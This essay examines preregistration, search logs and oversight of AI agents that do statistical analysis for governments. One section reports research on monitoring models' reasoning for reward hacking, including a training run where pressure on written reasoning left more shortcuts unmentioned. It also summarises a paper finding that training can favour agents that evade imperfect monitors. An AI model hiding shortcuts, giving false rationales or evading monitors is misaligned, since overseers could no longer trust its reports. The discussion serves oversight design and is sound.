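The researcher must also disclose the pilot history, including how many prompts and models she tried before settling on the final ones, and attest that data collection hasn't started. If she wants to adapt the design during the study, she must write the rule for doing so in advance. She must also list every robustness check she plans and report all of them.

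The paper reports results from 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. The language models appeared to show strong anchoring, no anchoring or the opposite effect, depending on the model, the prompt and the treatment of outliers. A researcher could have reported only three models with consistent results, chosen from a much larger set, and made this look like a robustness check.

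John Horton and colleagues argued that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. The paper replies that a low cost makes hidden search easier, so preregistration matters more. This seems right about the risk, but preregistration here still depends on the researcher's word. The paper concedes that a dishonest researcher can lie about the pilot history, but argues that a dated record makes lying riskier.

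Most of the template still applies when the analyst is an agent. A ministry would register the agent's version, the prompt and the rule for turning estimates into a verdict. It would also have to register the number of runs and how to combine them, such as taking the median of 20, because the same prompt can produce a different analysis each time. An official who reruns a registered prompt until she likes the answer is still doing specification search. An official, not the agent, should apply the verdict rule, because agents have dropped rules from their own plans.

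Each run of an experiment on agents generates new responses, so a registered run is a new test. This advantage does not carry over to policy data, because rerunning a minimum-wage regression generates no new data. The date on the plan is therefore less informative than the date the analyst first opened the data, which whoever holds the data is best placed to record. A statistics office could withhold a file until the analyst has deposited a plan. This works for confidential tax records but not for data already on the web.

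### Waiting for a model that does not exist yet

Thomas and colleagues propose a clever way to preregister studies that use language models as measuring instruments, as when a health agency has a model read thousands of hospital notes and classify the reason for each admission. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, then registers it with a rule that defines which future models are eligible. She runs the real analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. Because that model was not available when she registered the procedure, she cannot have tuned her prompt against it.

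The researchers tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the first, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI. The researchers presumed that none were. In the second, models compared the calories in 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days. The later day was no lower on average. The researchers tried 11 configurations, some with leading prompts, on 20 models from four companies. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the later day as lower in at least 53% of the pairs.

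| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Successful hacks | 23 | 44 |
| Failed on the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
| Carried over to the next model | 26% | 27% |
| Success rate across all valid combinations | 12% | 24% |

The last row, calculated from their published results, helps explain the others. For the food diaries, a hack that had worked on one model was hardly more likely than any other configuration to work on the next. With 100 pairs, a fair coin would give at least 53 heads about 31% of the time, so many of these hacks may have worked by luck and would not carry over to the next model. For the peer reviews, a successful hack was about twice as likely as the average configuration to work again. Some of those prompts probably pushed models generally towards the wrong answer, so waiting for the next model protects less against them.

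Thomas and colleagues also followed their own advice. They registered the experiment on March 25, 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Seven configurations had worked on the previous model, and only one worked on Grok. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small. When they added real effects of known size to the diary data, the next model detected them about as often as a repeat run on the same model did.

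Waiting for a newer model without committing to a configuration would not have stopped a researcher from searching for one that succeeded. At least one configuration succeeded on four of the six models released after the registration. A researcher could also register many configurations privately and reveal only the one that works. Registries make this harder by blocking near-duplicates or publishing every plan after a delay.

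The method is much less useful for a regression, because a script that regresses teenage employment on the minimum wage gives the same estimate whichever model runs it. A ministry could adapt the idea by registering a question and a prompt, then giving the whole analysis to the next eligible agent. It couldn't test the prompt on that agent and adjust it to get a preferred result. But if the prompt specifies teenagers, that choice would still shape the analysis, and a hint about the wanted answer might too.

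The median wait for a new model was about ten days. That delay hardly matters for a study of the minimum wage, but an epidemic that doubles every three and a half days would grow roughly sevenfold in that time.

### Having an agent attack the result

Fa and Culjak would use inexpensive computing to try to refute claims. Under their falsification-first standard, a claim from an agent's analysis of existing data is incomplete until it comes with the best attempt to refute it. They would treat the claim as a hypothesis until an experiment confirmed it. Researchers always knew they should try to refute their own claims, but each extra check took time away from the next paper. That excuse is much weaker now that agents can run the checks.

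Their demonstration used the 2017–2018 data from NHANES, the American health survey used in the formulaic papers. They told one agent to find evidence that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and another to find no association. Both agents had to make defensible choices.

| | Change in depression score per 10 nmol/L of vitamin D | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
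| Told to find a link | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 | 0.0006 |
| Told to find none | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 | 0.855 |

Fa and Culjak present these as conflicting conclusions, and they do conflict, but the first agent's estimate of −0.045 lies inside the second agent's interval, which is more than twice as wide as the first's. The second agent's estimate is essentially zero, but its analysis was too imprecise to rule out the effect the first agent found. The depression score runs from 0 to 27, so even the statistically significant effect is tiny. An overseer who receives a null result should check which effects the interval rules out, and should scrutinize an agent's attempted refutation as closely as the original claim.

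A refuting agent can also p-hack in reverse by trying 100 specifications and reporting only the one in which the effect vanishes. Fa and Culjak point to POPPER, an agent system that handles repeated testing more carefully. It designs a sequence of tests that a true hypothesis should pass, converts each p-value into an e-value, a score that averages at most 1 if there is no effect, and multiplies the scores. If three tests give 4, 3 and 2, the product is 24. When there is no effect, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, no matter when the agent stops. This guarantee holds only if each test is valid given the earlier ones and the agent counts them all, including the failures.

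Requiring experimental confirmation is too strict for many policies, because a government can't run a trial of a national lockdown. But a ministry could easily require a serious attempt at refutation, carried out by an agent that somebody else controls, with the tests listed beforehand.

### What a search log has to hold

If nobody fixed the analysis in advance, the log is the only direct evidence of a search. It has to record much more than the regressions to be useful.

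| What the log records | What an overseer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Every model fitted, with its code, data version and result | How many specifications there were, and where the reported one ranks |
| Every look at the data, including plots and summaries | Whether the plan came before the first look |
| Every prompt, including standing instructions | Whether anyone hinted at an answer |
| Runs that crashed or that somebody stopped | Whether the analyst abandoned unwelcome results |
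| Other sessions and agents that used the same data | Whether the log covers the whole search |

The last row is the hardest to guarantee. An analyst can run an exploratory session on her own laptop, delete it and begin a clean one for the ministry. Software can make tampering detectable by adding to each log entry a short code computed from the previous entry, so that deleting an entry breaks the chain. An intact chain shows that nobody has altered that log, but it doesn't rule out other logs, such as one from a deleted session.

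The agency can close this gap only if it controls the data. In Shin's forecasting searches, the agent got its scores from an evaluator it could not edit. If such an evaluator also writes the log, and the data exist nowhere else, every result will be logged. With public data, a log can't rule out an unlogged session, so the overseer has to compare the result with other defensible analyses instead.

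A reviewer can check a long search log without reading every entry. Miao and colleagues' reference set began with about 6,000 specifications, which would take 100 hours to read at one minute each. A short script can instead count the fits, rank the reported estimate among them, and compare the date of the plan with the date of the first look at the data. The reviewer can then read the few entries around the point where the analyst settled on the final specification.

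### Reasons that are not the real ones

Those entries will usually contain the agent's explanation of its choice, and the explanation may be wrong. An agent might write that it dropped restaurant workers because the sample was small, even though it kept an equally small sample that gave a more welcome result.

Written reasoning is still worth keeping. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues) found that a second model was far better at catching reward hacking in coding tasks when it read a model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and outputs. Even a weaker model could do the monitoring. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends more monitoring of reasoning, but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile, because developers' choices can make the reasoning less informative.

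Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, describes a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

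Suppose the 26% applies to the number of shortcuts. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, 89 were mentioned and 11 were not. By the end there would be 126, of which 80 were mentioned and 46 were not. A monitor that counted only mentioned shortcuts would have recorded an improvement of about 10%, even though the behaviour had got worse and the number of unmentioned shortcuts had roughly quadrupled.

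The run was small and not part of any production model. But mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning, presumably from whatever scored the model. This is decent evidence that the direct pressure caused the drop in mentions. Google could still find the unmentioned shortcuts by looking at the solutions. So in a search log, the computer's record of what the agent ran deserves more trust than the agent's explanation of its reasons.

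### If honest logs get people into trouble

A ministry that rejects every report with a long search log would apply similar pressure to its analysts. Suppose a disclosed search costs an analyst D, and a hidden one costs H if somebody discovers it, which happens with probability d. Hiding the search pays whenever

d × H < D

If the ministry discovers one hidden search in five and treats it the same as a disclosed one, the expected loss from hiding a search is only a fifth of the loss from disclosing it. To make disclosure the better choice, the penalty for a discovered hidden search would have to be more than five times the loss from disclosing.

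*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to the training of agents. The agents earn rewards for finishing a task and receive penalties when an imperfect monitor catches a violation. If breaking a rule still increases an agent's average reward after penalties, training can favour agents that treat the rule as an obstacle. More training may make them better at evading the monitor. The paper argues that a better monitor helps but does not remove the incentive to break rules.

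A ministry doesn't train the agents it uses, so one rejected report won't teach an agent to hide anything. But its analysts will learn from the rejection, and they may settle on the prompts, settings and products that leave the shortest logs. Companies that sell to them have a reason to offer products that leave short logs.

An estimate that an agent picked from 100 is weaker evidence than one from a specification it fixed in advance, so disclosing the search has to have some consequences. The ministry can keep them mild by accepting the report, publishing the other 99 results beside the chosen estimate and giving that estimate less weight. It should reserve penalties for analysts who leave sessions out of the search log.

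### When the check becomes the goal

Hullman objects to all of these checks if reviewers use them to filter research, because people who are rewarded for a visible signal put more effort into it and less into whatever nobody measures, such as better theory or choosing the right quantity to estimate. Hullman makes the same argument in the blog post *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, calling the problem a preoccupation with "rigor signaling." A commenter on the post quotes the psychologist David Klonsky, who argues that badges for preregistration have turned a useful tool into a goal in itself.

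Hullman also argues that an inference can still be valid if the analyst looked at the data first, provided the calculation of uncertainty accounts for how the analyst made their choices. Reusable holdouts or corrections for multiple tests can do this. A rule that demands preregistration would penalise exploratory work for no good statistical reason.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* argues that a plan can commit to a range of estimates or a multiverse analysis as easily as to one significance test, and that researchers can still explore as long as they label the work as exploratory. This is a partial reply that addresses the complaint about exploration better than the one about incentives, because an official may ignore anything labelled exploratory.

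The objection is strongest for journal editors, who have to judge whether a paper is good science. An overseer in a ministry has the narrower task of checking whether someone chose the model for the answer it gave. The analysts she oversees already have a strong incentive to please the minister, and dropping the checks wouldn't remove it. Some checks are also harder to game than others. An analyst can fill a robustness table with hand-picked regressions, but she can't easily fake a plan deposited before the statistics office released the data.

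Hullman wants to keep automated checks but thinks any version of them can be gamed. Whoever proposes a check should state what it detects, what that is supposed to reveal, which decision depends on it and how people will adapt. A search log, for example, might show the number of fits run before the reported one. That number would be evidence of how much selection was possible, and a high count would lead the ministry to order an independent reanalysis. Analysts would probably adapt by doing their exploring outside the log. A ministry that writes this down in advance is less likely to treat a short log as evidence that the model is correct.

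### The rules that govern official models

Existing government rules cover many issues related to hidden search but do not quite cover hidden search itself. The main British guidance is the Aqua Book, which HM Treasury issued in 2015 after modelling errors had forced the Department for Transport to cancel a rail franchise competition. It assigns commissioning, analysis and quality assurance to different people. Under the guidance, analysis should be repeatable, unbiased and open about uncertainty, with more checking when more is at stake.

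The 2015 edition predates AI agents, but its principles apply to government analysis whatever tool the analyst uses, so a model built by an agent needs the same assurance as a spreadsheet. But the guidance assumes an analyst who can explain the modelling choices. If an agent made those choices in 15 minutes, the person who signs the form may never have known there were alternatives.

In May 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, which calls for US federal science to be reproducible, transparent about error and uncertainty, open to falsification and accepting of negative results. Agencies are to publish the data and models behind influential findings, including source code where applicable. The order has no separate rules for AI agents, so an agency would have to apply these general duties to their work.

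An agency could follow either document and still publish only one of 120 fitted specifications. The final code would run, another team could reproduce its results, and the report could disclose its standard errors. Neither document specifically requires a count of the models that the analyst fitted and dropped. The American order also has a senior appointee review alleged violations, and an appointee may have a stake in the answer. The Aqua Book's separate assurer is a better safeguard, as long as the assurer doesn't report to the person who commissioned the model.

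A department could fill the gap without new legislation. Its contract for a model could require the analyst to deposit a plan before the data arrive and to work in a logged workspace that the department controls. The department could then print the number of fitted specifications next to the headline estimate, so that a minister would see, for example, that an estimate of 10,000 lost jobs was one of 340 results.
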